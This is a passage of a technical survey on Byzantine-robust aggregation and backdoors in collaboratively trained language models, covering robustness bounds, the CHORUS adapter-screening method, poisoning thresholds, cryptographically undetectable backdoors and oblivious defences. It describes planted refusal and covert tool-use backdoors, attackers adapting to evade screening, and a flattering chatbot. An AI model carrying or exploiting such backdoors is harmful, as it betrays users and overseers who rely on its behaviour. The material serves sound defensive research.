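The usual definition of a robust rule comes from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*. An aggregation rule $F$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any $n$ updates and for every group $S$ of $n - f$ contributors,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the group's average. The left side is the squared distance between the rule's result and that average. The right side is $\kappa$ times the group's variance, which measures how much its members differ. The inequality has to hold for every possible group because the server doesn't know which one is honest.

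In the five-contributor example, the honest updates have a variance of 0.005. The trimmed mean's squared error is 0.0011, or 0.22 times the variance. The plain mean's squared error is 4.84, or 968 times the variance, and more extreme false updates would increase it without limit. The plain mean therefore has no finite $\kappa$.

No rule can satisfy the definition unless honest contributors are in the majority. Suppose five of ten contributors send 1 and the other five send −1. Either half could be the honest one, and the server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any answer is badly wrong in at least one of them. Each identity counts as a separate contributor in the theorem, so one person with enough identities can make up the majority.

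Even with an honest majority, Allouah and colleagues showed that $\kappa$ can't be smaller than $f/(n-2f)$:

| Byzantine contributors out of 100 | Smallest possible $\kappa$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.125 |
| 25 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 2 |
| 49 | 24.5 |

Actual rules do worse than this, and it can be hard to establish by how much. Practitioners had long preferred MultiKrum to Krum because it performed better, but nobody had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. With ten Byzantine contributors out of 100, their formulas put Krum's worst-case $\kappa$ between 1.20 and 6.56, and MultiKrum's between 0.50 and 2.62 when it averages 90 updates. Krum does badly partly because it returns a single update, which can be far from the average even if its sender is honest.

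The reason to care about $\kappa$ is that it limits how well training can go. Let $L_H(w)$ be the average loss of the honest contributors on their own data when the model has weights $w$. Let $G^2$ be a limit on heterogeneity: at any weights, honest contributors' gradients differ from their average by at most $G^2$, in mean squared distance. Allouah and colleagues proved that after $T$ rounds of gradient descent with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule, the server can find weights $\hat{w}$ for which

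$$\|\nabla L_H(\hat{w})\|^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4C\,(L_H(w_0) - L^*)}{T}$$

The left side is the squared size of the gradient, which is zero where a small step would no longer reduce the loss. On the right, $C$ limits how sharply gradients can change, $w_0$ are the starting weights and $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss. The second term shrinks as training goes on, but the first does not, so $4\kappa G^2$ is an error floor. It rises with the Byzantine share, which increases $\kappa$, and with heterogeneity, which increases $G$. If all honest contributors have the same gradients, $G$ is zero and so is the floor.

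The assumption that a single limit $G$ holds at all possible weights is strong, and it fails for some simple problems. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) replaces it with a limit that can grow as the overall gradient grows, which covers many more problems and fits experimental results better. The result still depends on the coordinator's choice of $f$. If more than $f$ contributors were Byzantine, the theorem doesn't apply, and the training record may not show that there were too many.

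### Honest contributors with rare data

Suppose ten hospitals train a diagnostic model together. Two of them treat a rare disease that the other eight never see, and one of the model's weights helps to recognise that disease. In each round, these two hospitals send +1 for this weight and the others send 0. All ten are honest, and the plain average is 0.2.

The median is 0. With $f = 2$, the trimmed mean drops both +1s and is also 0, and Krum would select 0 if this were the model's only weight. The same thing happens every round, so the model never learns to recognise the disease. Clipping with $v = 0$ and $\tau = 0.5$ does better, giving 0.1, which is half the effect the two hospitals should have had.

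Two attackers trying to make the model diagnose a disease that patients did not have could send exactly the same numbers as those two hospitals, and discarding the numbers would then be right. A server that receives only the numbers cannot distinguish the two cases. An unusual update is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing, and a coordinator who excluded or fined contributors for sending outliers would often punish those with the rarest data.

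This happens in practice too. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained a digit-recognition model with 20 contributors and no attackers. Some digits were much rarer than others. They compared contributors with similar data to contributors with different data:

| Rule | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, different data |
|---|---|---|
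| Plain mean | 98.79% | 98.75% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% |
| Clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% |

With different data, models trained with Krum and the median learned mainly the two or three most common digits. This is a concern for training language models with these rules, because much of language consists of rare cases. The same three researchers had already warned in their paper on momentum against using the median or Krum where gradients have many extreme but legitimate values, as they typically do in language tasks.

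Attackers can exploit the problem without sending anything false. In the mimic attack, they all copy one honest contributor, whose data then count several times over. With five attackers among 25 contributors who held different data, accuracy fell to 64.27% with the median and 37.33% with Krum, but was 92.73% with the plain mean. Gauntlet's assigned-data check targets this kind of copying, but it requires the validator to know what each contributor trained on, and in federated learning the validator doesn't know that.

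Karimireddy and colleagues propose a solution called bucketing, which shuffles the updates into small groups and averages each group before applying the robust rule. Updates from rare data then stand out less, but one attacker can corrupt its whole group's average.

### The case for impossibility

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, use a short proof to show that no cleverer rule could avoid the hospitals' difficulty altogether. Suppose eight contributors send −1 and two send +1, and the server knows that two of the ten are Byzantine. If they are the two who sent +1, the honest average is −1. If they are two of those who sent −1, the honest contributors are six at −1 and two at +1, and their average is −0.5. The best the server can do is answer −0.75, which is wrong by 0.25 in both cases. More generally, if $N$ contributors' updates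 can lie up to a distance $\Delta$ from zero, every rule has a case in which it is off by at least

$$\frac{f}{N-f}\,\Delta$$

Training inherits the problem. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, proved that the final loss can be forced above its minimum by an amount of order

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

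where $\zeta^2$ limits heterogeneity, as $G^2$ did above, and $\mu$ describes how steep the loss is away from its minimum. This holds even if the attackers follow the training procedure exactly and corrupt only their own data. Evidence that every contributor ran the correct software would not lower the floor.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues build a much broader argument on results like these. Large language models learn from text that users write, and more data will not remove the differences between users, who complete a phrase such as "vaccines are" differently because they disagree. The models also have a huge number of weights and, the argument goes, perform best when they memorise their training data. Each extra weight adds a dimension in which honest updates can differ, so $\Delta$ should grow roughly with the square root of the number of weights. Since training consists largely of averaging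 updates, it can't be easier to secure than averaging. They conclude that an accurate large model cannot also be secure, and call for a moratorium on rushed deployment.

The paper's example is a model with a trillion weights and one malicious user in every thousand. The squared error is then at least a million, so the error is at least 1,000. Honest updates in the same example can have a length of a million, so the attackers can shift the average by about a thousandth of the size of such an update. This does not prove that security is impossible. The stronger concern is that attackers choose the direction of the shift, because a tiny change aimed at one behaviour may matter more than a large random one.

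The argument also has an exception, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge. If honest contributors all draw plenty of data from the same source and are in the majority, robust training is possible. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives the error for the trimmed mean in that setting. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, it is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

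where $\alpha$ is the Byzantine share, $m$ the number of contributors and, in this formula only, $n$ the number of examples each one holds. With a tenth of 100 contributors Byzantine and 10,000 examples each, both terms are 0.001. Recruiting more contributors reduces only the second term, but giving each of them more data reduces both.

Open training runs come fairly close to this exception, because the coordinator can hand out random portions of one collection of text, as Covenant AI roughly did. The impossibility argument applies much more strongly to federated learning on private records and to models that learn from users' conversations and ratings, where contributors are included because they differ.

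### How far better rules help

Later work shows that the lower bounds are about as bad as it gets, at least for loss. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that the trimmed mean with momentum reaches their lower bound, up to constant factors, for a broad class of loss functions. Allouah and colleagues did something similar for general losses with nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of its $n - f$ nearest updates, including itself, before applying a robust rule. If the original rule has coefficient $\kappa$, the combination has a coefficient of at most

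$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa + 1)$$

With one Byzantine contributor in 100, this lowers the best proven limit for Krum from 5.89 to 0.56. With ten, the formula gives 6.72, slightly worse than the 6.56 for Krum alone, so the proof does not establish a benefit in that case.

In experiments, mixing helped at much higher Byzantine shares. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit-recognition model with 17 contributors, four of them Byzantine, whose data differed greatly. Without attackers, accuracy was 98.03%. They then tried five attacks on each rule and recorded the worst result:

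| Rule | Worst accuracy, rule alone | Worst accuracy with mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19% | 70.07% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.48% | 75.20% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45% | 79.04% |

Random guessing would get about 10%. Mixing is a large improvement, but even the best combination lost 19 percentage points on one of the easiest tasks in machine learning. Calling a rule optimal in theory means only that no other rule's worst-case error grows more slowly with the Byzantine share and with heterogeneity.

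In large models, rules that treat each weight separately can miss an attack spread thinly over all of them. Suppose a model has a million weights, honest updates vary independently by about 1 in each, and several attackers add 0.1 to every one. No single value looks odd, but along the direction in which all the weights rise together, the attackers are 100 away while honest updates still vary by about 1. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) explains that without stronger assumptions about the data, the errors of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean exceed the optimum by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of weights.

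Earlier statistical methods repeatedly find the direction in which updates vary most and remove the updates that lie far out along it. They are too slow for neural networks because their running time grows at least with the square of $d$. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) presents RandEigen, which finds the direction with a fast randomised method and takes time roughly proportional to $nd$. Its error depends on how much honest updates vary in the direction where they vary most, not on the number of weights. It was over 300 times faster than an earlier method for updates with more than 8,000 values, and it countered all ten attacks tested. Without an attack, it reduced accuracy by at most 2%. The proof requires fewer than one contributor in twelve to be Byzantine, though the method still worked in tests with one in five.

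RandEigen answers part of the impossibility argument. If disagreement among honest contributors is spread evenly over a trillion directions, they differ little along any one of them, which leaves attackers little room. But if honest contributors disagree strongly along one direction, perhaps on a political question, attackers can push the model along it without standing out.

Limiting the error in each round may not be enough to protect the finished model. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, studied two simple kinds of model, linear and logistic regression, trained with clipping or the geometric median, another robust rule. With $H$ honest examples and $P$ poisoned ones, attackers can almost certainly make any model they like a stopping point for training once the number of weights reaches

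$$D \ge \frac{169\,H^2}{P^2}$$

With one poisoned example for every hundred honest ones, a model with 1.7 million weights is large enough for the attack. In high dimensions, honest gradients point in nearly unrelated directions and mostly cancel, while the attackers' gradients can all point the same way. The theorem shows that attackers who cannot control any single gradient may still be able to choose where training stops. It does not establish that training will reach the attackers' model, and Hoang extends the idea to neural networks only informally.

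All these defences assume the worst possible attack. The plain mean can be the better choice against weaker attackers. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, considered attackers who give their examples wrong labels but otherwise train honestly. In one test, one contributor in ten relabelled every digit $b$ as $9 - b$. The plain mean gave the most accurate model when each digit's images belonged to a single contributor. When all contributors had similar data, the mean did worse than the robust rules in the simplest model they tested.

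The reason is that wrong labels can push a gradient only so far, whereas a robust rule throws away honest differences in every round. If $\delta$ is the share of poisoned contributors and $\xi$ measures heterogeneity, the mean's error is of order $\delta^2\xi^2$ when data differ greatly. For the trimmed mean it is of order

$$\frac{\delta^2\xi^2}{(1-2\delta)^2}$$

which is 1.6 times as large when a tenth of the contributors are poisoned and 25 times as large when four tenths are. Farhadkhani and colleagues' result, that robust rules are optimal even against poisoned data, doesn't contradict this, because they allow poisoned data to cause unlimited disturbance.

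The right rule therefore depends on what contributors control. A plain average may be reasonable if users only rate answers and the coordinator does the training, but it is reckless if contributors compute their own updates. The risk from people who write whole training examples is somewhere in between. By Hoang's reasoning, someone who chooses the input as well as the label can do about $\sqrt{D}$ times as much harm as someone who only flips labels.

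### Why a good average can still behave badly

These theorems limit the distance between two sets of weights, or the average loss on honest contributors' data. Neither measures a model's dispositions. Rearranging the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, can change the weights greatly without changing the model's answers. A small change to the weights can also plant a backdoor that hardly affects the loss. If the trigger appears in one passage in a million and the planted behaviour raises the loss on those passages by 5, the average loss rises by 0.000005, which is too small to detect beneath any realistic error floor.

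Karimireddy and colleagues say their bucketing paper is concerned with a model's overall accuracy, and they call backdoor attacks a challenging and open problem. Lee and colleagues warn that an attack might succeed without biasing any single training step by much. RandEigen stopped the backdoor attacks they tried, but many known attacks produce the unusually large gradients that it removes. An attacker who knows this can aim for a smaller update, and only experiments can show how far a planted behaviour then spreads.

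The theorems also take the average of honest contributions as the target, which assumes that a model trained only by honest people would be acceptable. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reject this assumption, pointing out that real users write hate speech and misinformation, and that copying what is popular means neglecting important subjects that few people discuss. For example, one version of GPT-4o may have become flattering partly because users sincerely liked such answers.

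A robust rule could make such a problem worse. Suppose ten honest people rate a chatbot's answers. Eight enjoy flattery, and each of their updates adds 1 to a weight that produces it. The other two find it dishonest, and each of their updates subtracts 1. The plain mean is +0.6. The median is +1, and so is the trimmed mean with $f = 2$, because it drops both objectors' updates as outliers. Nobody here is Byzantine, so the responsibility lies largely with the coordinator, who decided to train on what users like and chose a rule that ignores the minority.

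## Planted behaviour and how contributions are screened for it

Aggregation rules work on the numbers that contributors send, and a backdoor can change those numbers so little that the change looks like normal variation between contributors. The alternative is to run each contribution and observe its behaviour, but the tester doesn't know which input triggers the backdoor.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHORUS, a screening method for networks with no central server. In these networks, organisations with private data each fine-tune an adapter for the same base model and swap adapters with a few neighbours, so nobody can compare all the contributions.

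### How one node infects the others

The main experiments used 16 nodes with three neighbours each. In each of 24 rounds, every node trained its adapter on its own instructions and answers, sent it to its neighbours, and averaged it with the three adapters it received. One node was an attacker whose adapter made the model refuse harmless requests that contained a certain word. Such a backdoor is easy to overlook because well-behaved models also refuse some requests.

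For about twelve rounds the honest nodes behaved almost as if there were no attacker. Then their refusals rose steeply. By the last round, the worst-hit honest node refused 78% of requests containing the trigger word, compared with 5% in a network without an attacker. Biswas and colleagues call this percentage the attack success rate. The honest nodes had never trained on a poisoned example (one written to plant a behaviour). They had acquired the backdoor through averaging and then passed it on to their own neighbours.

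Blame is harder to assign when a backdoor spreads between nodes. An investigator who tested the adapters in round 24 would find the backdoor in several nodes, most of them innocent carriers. Tracing it to its source would require a record of who sent what in the earlier rounds. The operators of the carrier nodes unknowingly helped spread the backdoor, so whether they deserve any blame depends on whether they should have screened what they merged.

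Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that a participant who holds only some of a model's layers can plant a backdoor, so adapters are not the only way to plant one.

### Two tests and a vote

A node using CHORUS has no clean reference model, but it can prompt any adapter it receives and has one trusted adapter, its own.

The first test relies on language models' tendency to imitate examples in their prompt. The receiving node shows the adapter two ordinary questions with ordinary answers, then a harmless request that contains an odd word and gets a refusal. It then adds another harmless request with the same odd word. A clean adapter usually answers, but one with a refusal backdoor tends to copy the refusal. The node repeats this with 30 prompts and flags the adapter if it refuses more than 25% of them.

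The test detects a general tendency to refuse on cue, so the odd word does not have to be the attacker's trigger. When Biswas and colleagues used "the" in one experiment, the backdoored adapter still refused 60% of the time, compared with 6.7% for a clean one.

A single node's score can be misleading by chance, so all the nodes that received the same adapter share their scores and reject it if more than half are above 25%. With three receivers, at least two scores must be above 25%. A malicious receiver can report a false score but cannot form a majority alone.

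The second test looks for a refusal that the adapter has memorised. The node gives the adapter similar prompts with no refusal in them and collects phrases that keep turning up in its answers. For each suspicious phrase $y$, it measures how much more likely the adapter becomes to produce $y$ after seeing it in an example:

$$\Delta(\theta, y) = \text{average of}\;\big[\ell_\theta(y \mid \text{shown}) - \ell_\theta(y \mid \text{not shown})\big]$$

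Here $\theta$ is the adapter and $\ell_\theta$ is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the phrase, divided by the phrase's length in tokens. An adapter that has never learned the phrase gains a lot from seeing it. One that already knows it by heart gains almost nothing. The node then divides the received adapter's gain by the gain of its own:

$$r(y) = \frac{\Delta(\theta_{\text{received}}, y)}{\Delta(\theta_{\text{own}}, y)}$$

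The node rejects the adapter if $r$ is below 0.1 for any phrase. For one refusal recovered from the attacker, the receivers' own adapters gained about 1.07, which makes each token nearly three times as likely. The attacker's adapter gained −0.08, so the ratio was −0.07. Across the runs with one, two and three attackers, the attackers' ratios were at most 0.024 and the honest nodes' ratios were at least 0.110. Stock phrases such as "Here is the" could cause false alarms because every adapter has learned them, so the node discards phrases that barely affect its own adapter.

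In this test, receivers share a list of phrases but not their verdicts. A malicious receiver can add phrases to the list, but each node still takes its own measurements.

An adapter has to pass both tests. The first gets weaker with time, and the second misses the attacker in some early rounds, while the node is still collecting phrases. The attacker's average score on the first test fell from 93% in round 3 to 47% in round 24, probably because its adapter had memorised the trigger so thoroughly that examples in the prompt hardly affected it. Separately, the tests caught 90% and 92% of the attacker's adapters, and together they caught all of them.

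A node stops merging a neighbour's adapters after two rejections in a row, and ejects the neighbour if three more follow within five rounds. It rechecks ejected neighbours every ten rounds so that an honest one can rejoin.

### What the screening achieved

Biswas and colleagues compared CHORUS with AlignIns, a detector that rejects adapters whose weights point in a different direction from the others. They used two base models and two collections of instructions. They measured attack success as the average across the attacker's three neighbours.

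| Model and data | Attack success, no defence | With AlignIns | With CHORUS | Honest adapters rejected, AlignIns | Honest adapters rejected, CHORUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 48.2% | 23.0% | 1.9% | 37.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 53.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 62.6% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 35.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 60.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 35.7% | 4.7% |

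CHORUS cut attack success from 48–63% to at most 2.2%, within 0.6 percentage points of a defence given the attacker's identity in advance. The remainder is mostly refusals that a clean model would also give. No honest node went above 10% in any round.

AlignIns also stopped the attack in three of the four settings. In the fourth, it failed in one of three runs and left a node completely backdoored. More seriously, it rejected more than a third of honest adapters. A node with three neighbours compares very few adapters, and one of them always differs most from the rest. AlignIns was designed for a server that receives every update, so this test puts it at a slight disadvantage, but it rejected 48% of honest adapters in the first round even when Biswas and colleagues let it compare all 16.

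Those rejections changed the model's loss by only about 0.01 to 0.02, but they matter more for fairness. Like the outlier-based rules, AlignIns penalises contributors for being different. CHORUS rejects an adapter for something it does, which is a much better reason to exclude a contributor, and the scores are evidence that others can check.

Rounds took three to four times as long with CHORUS because of the extra computation, while the extra messages came to only about 400 bytes per adapter. A small organisation might reasonably say that it couldn't spare the computing time.

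### What CHORUS cannot screen for

CHORUS detects only refusal backdoors. Its first test counts refusals by searching for eighteen phrases such as "I cannot", and its second looks for a fixed piece of text. If a backdoor made a model praise a company or write insecure code, the model's answers wouldn't contain any of the eighteen phrases and might have no fixed wording to find.

The method also needs an honest majority among every node's neighbours. Biswas and colleagues tested it with up to three attackers, but placed them so that each honest node had exactly one malicious neighbour. If 10 of 100 nodes were malicious and each node had three random neighbours, about three nodes would have two or more malicious neighbours. In a permissionless network, someone could create such malicious majorities deliberately by registering many identities. Two malicious receivers could also vote to reject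 an honest node's adapter.

An attacker who knows about the screening can prepare for it. Biswas and colleagues tested one that had trained against the first test. Its neighbours ejected it in round 5, as they had the ordinary attacker, but when they rechecked it in round 15, all three gave it scores below 25%, and only the second test kept it out. Biswas and colleagues report no experiment with an attacker that trained against the second test, so that test may not keep its perfect record against one.

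### How few poisoned examples are enough

In the CHORUS experiments, the attacker poisoned 15% or 30% of its own data. A much smaller share can be enough when everyone's data are pooled. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

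For the largest models, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text, or about 420,000 tokens. A single contributor to Covenant-72B processed 28 times as many tokens in one round. Such an attack is a tiny share of the contributions, which is how the robust aggregation theorems measure attacks. But clean text rarely contains the trigger, so adding more of it probably does little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned documents.

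Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to whether the model learned a backdoor. They said they had not shown that such a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or that a few hundred examples are enough to plant more complicated behaviour.

Work from 2026 suggests that both reservations were justified. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a backdoor in a model with 4 billion weights, so that an AI agent would secretly use one of its tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common only from about 1,000. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, as 750 could fail even when they made up 49% of it.

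*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports tests of a model of the same size after three further stages of training. When 0.01% or 0.0005% of the original text was poisoned, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. The smaller amount is about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. With 0.1% poisoned, the trigger worked on 20% of prompts. These were single runs, but they suggest that later training removes much of what a very small attack achieves. Testing too early can also underestimate an attack. In the run with 0.1% poisoned, the trigger worked on only 0.2% of prompts straight after the first stage, but on 22.5% after the next.

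Checking entries one at a time, the obvious defence, can fail. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that a set of poisoned examples that did not plant a backdoor by itself did so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The clean examples made it easier for the model to learn that the trigger distinguished the two kinds. A reviewer would have been right to approve each clean example, even though adding them made the collection more dangerous.

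### How volunteer projects check entries and ratings

OpenAssistant was an attempt to build a chatbot's training data from volunteers' work. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people produced 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings. Volunteers did most of the checking. Several people reviewed each opening prompt before anyone could reply to it. The system automatically removed any message that several users had marked as spam, and sent possible hate speech or personal information to human moderators. Several volunteers ranked competing answers, and a voting method combined their rankings.

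Contributors earned points for their work, and many of these points depended on how others later judged it. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which listed the users with the most complaints and negative ratings, and they could delete everything a user had written. If a contributor turned out to be malicious, the project could therefore remove their entries and train again, which is an advantage over projects where contributors train a shared set of weights.

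These checks work well against spam and abuse but less well against entries that look reasonable, especially because a small number of very active users supplied much of the data. A few hundred messages would have been about 0.2% of the collection, and one such user could easily have contributed them. Furukawa and Oprea's filters performed poorly, which suggests that automatic checking would not have fixed this weakness.

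Reviewers also disagree about honest work. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic tried having paid crowdworkers rate one another's conversations and found that agreement between author and reviewer was a poor guide to quality. Choosing the better answer became harder as conversations grew more sophisticated.

Contributors can also plant behaviour through ratings. Hillel and colleagues found that a single rater could change what a model asserts with only hundreds of votes, and could also make it produce false financial news and insecure code. The model's scores on general tests hardly changed. *SAFER* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a backdoor, and others in which reversing 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model.

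Theoretical results are more mixed. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds new comparisons may need a great many, and a later attack that succeeds by reversing a few well-chosen existing ones. Someone who can alter stored comparisons is more dangerous than someone who can only add new ones, so access to the stored data needs at least as much protection as the sign-up page.

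A coordinator could also drop unreliable raters, but this changes the model's values as well as its security. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed highly inconsistent raters from two collections, which changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Many of those raters were presumably unsure rather than malicious. Whoever sets such a filter partly decides how the model will behave, and should have to explain that choice.

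### Testing the finished model

If a backdoor gets past these checks, the releaser has one more chance to find it before publication. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, spent several years on this problem in its TrojAI programme. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, which is fast but works best on small models. The other works backwards to find an input that triggers the planted behaviour, which takes much more computation but was arguably more successful, particularly as models grew.

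Neither transferred easily from one kind of AI to another, and Reese and colleagues regard large language models as an unsolved case because there are too many possible inputs to search. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model is also unsolved. Biswas and colleagues had similar trouble with two recent detectors for language models. One searches a model's own output for traces of the trigger and found none in 586,120 characters. The other classifies adapters by their weights and missed all 22 adapters from an attacker that had averaged its neighbours' work into its own.

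Finding a trigger in a model does not prove that someone planted it. The programme found that models also develop "natural" trojans by themselves, for instance by learning to recognise cows from the grass behind them. An attacker can exploit such a flaw just like a planted trigger.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools might improve these results, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it tell any applicant how to alter a few insignificant digits of an application so that the model approves it.

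Let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test $T$ that answers yes or no,

$$\big|\Pr[T(\tilde h) = \text{yes}] - \Pr[T(h) = \text{yes}]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is so small that the test is practically no better than a coin toss. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

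Goldwasser and colleagues described two ways to plant hidden behaviour in a model. The first works for any model, but it is hidden only from testers who can do no more than submit inputs and see outputs. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The model behaves normally unless its input carries a valid signature. If a valid code were one particular string of 128 bits, a trillion random guesses would have about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of hitting it.

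A tester can't detect the second kind even with all the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. To distinguish the tampered numbers from genuinely random ones, the tester would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues called their findings "decisive negative results towards current forms of accountability" where one party trains a model for another.

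The result depends on unproved, though widely trusted, cryptographic assumptions, and it assumes that the attacker trains the whole model. The second kind of construction covers only simple networks with one hidden layer, which are very different from modern language models. That attack fails if the client supplies the random numbers or several parties generate them jointly, provided the trainer can prove that it used them properly. CrowdGPT's public random seed is a small step in this direction.

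Later work removed one of the conditions. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to networks with many layers. Their backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs to which the model gives almost the same output. The backdoored and honest models are so alike statistically that unlimited computing power would hardly help to tell them apart. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, the advantage of the best possible test is at most about

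$$\sqrt{m/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of values in the input and $m$ the smaller number to which the first layer reduces them. If that layer turns a million values into 100, the advantage is about 0.01. But the first layer has to be a fixed random matrix that training never changes, whereas language models normally train theirs. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key could do better than its owner.

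### What the route into the model changes

The most useful reply for shared training concerns how the attacker gets in. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a backdoor planted only through the labels of training examples cannot have this kind of protection. Let $S$ be the attacker's labelled examples, $\text{Train}(S)$ the model they produce, and $B$ a check of whether the backdoor fires on an input $x$. Then

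$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

is a program that recognises triggers, and the attacker made it by ordinary learning from examples. An investigator with as many labelled examples can do the same. If the rule behind the trigger is too hard to learn, the investigator fails, but so does the attack, because the model could not learn it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With a learnable secret rule and 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86–94% accuracy and the investigator's with 85–93%. With a rule built to be unlearnable, both scored about 50%, no better than chance.

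The investigator needs the model's weights and many examples already known to contain the trigger or to lack it. These may come from deliberate attempts to break the model, or from an incident in which it has already done harm. In one experiment, Kaneko obtained them with an existing trigger-finding tool, which worked for triggers made of up to eight separate strings but mostly failed at ten. The tool was also given the planted response, which made its task easier. The result is therefore more useful for working out what somebody planted than for discovering that they planted anything.

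Contributors therefore present different risks according to what they supply:

| What the contributor controls | Can cryptography protect the backdoor? |
|---|---|
| Only ratings or labels | No, once an investigator has enough examples of the trigger |
| The random numbers used in training | Yes, in some types of network |
| The weights themselves | Yes, if the attacker writes the trigger check directly into them |

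People who write whole training examples are harder to place in the table. Kaneko's proof does not cover inputs designed around a secret key, although no known poisoning attack has used such inputs to get cryptographic protection. Contributors of updates, adapters and finished models are in the last row, but the known constructions assume that one party writes the whole model and do not show that the backdoor would survive averaging with other people's work.

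*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) analyses a different game, in which the attacker chooses the backdoored function directly and the trigger is chosen at random. With unlimited computing power, defence is as hard as learning. With realistic limits, it is easier than learning, except for functions complex enough that their workings can be hidden, where defence is impossible.

It may still be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it, much as washing your hands removes germs you can't see. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but is wrong on 15% of inputs. Instead of asking it for $x + y$, pick a random number $u$ and use

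$$x + y = (x + u) + (y - u)$$

The program now receives three queries, each on random-looking numbers, and returns three correct results about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer gives the correct sum almost every time. Someone who corrupted the program's answer to one particular sum would gain nothing, because the procedure never queries that sum directly.

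Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods can clean a model if the right answers nearly follow certain simple mathematical forms, such as a linear function or a polynomial. The methods work with addition because a sum can be split into random parts and put back together, but nobody knows how to do that with a request for medical advice.

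## Secure aggregation and the loss of traceability

Robust rules and behavioural tests both require someone to examine individual contributions. In federated learning, this can expose the data the method is supposed to protect. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. The neural network in such a keyboard usually has, for each word, at least one weight that changes only if that word occurs in the training text. Anyone who sees a phone's update can therefore list the words its owner recently typed.

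The server needs only the sum of the updates to compute their average. Secure aggregation gives it that sum and hides the individual updates, including any harmful ones.

### How the masks cancel

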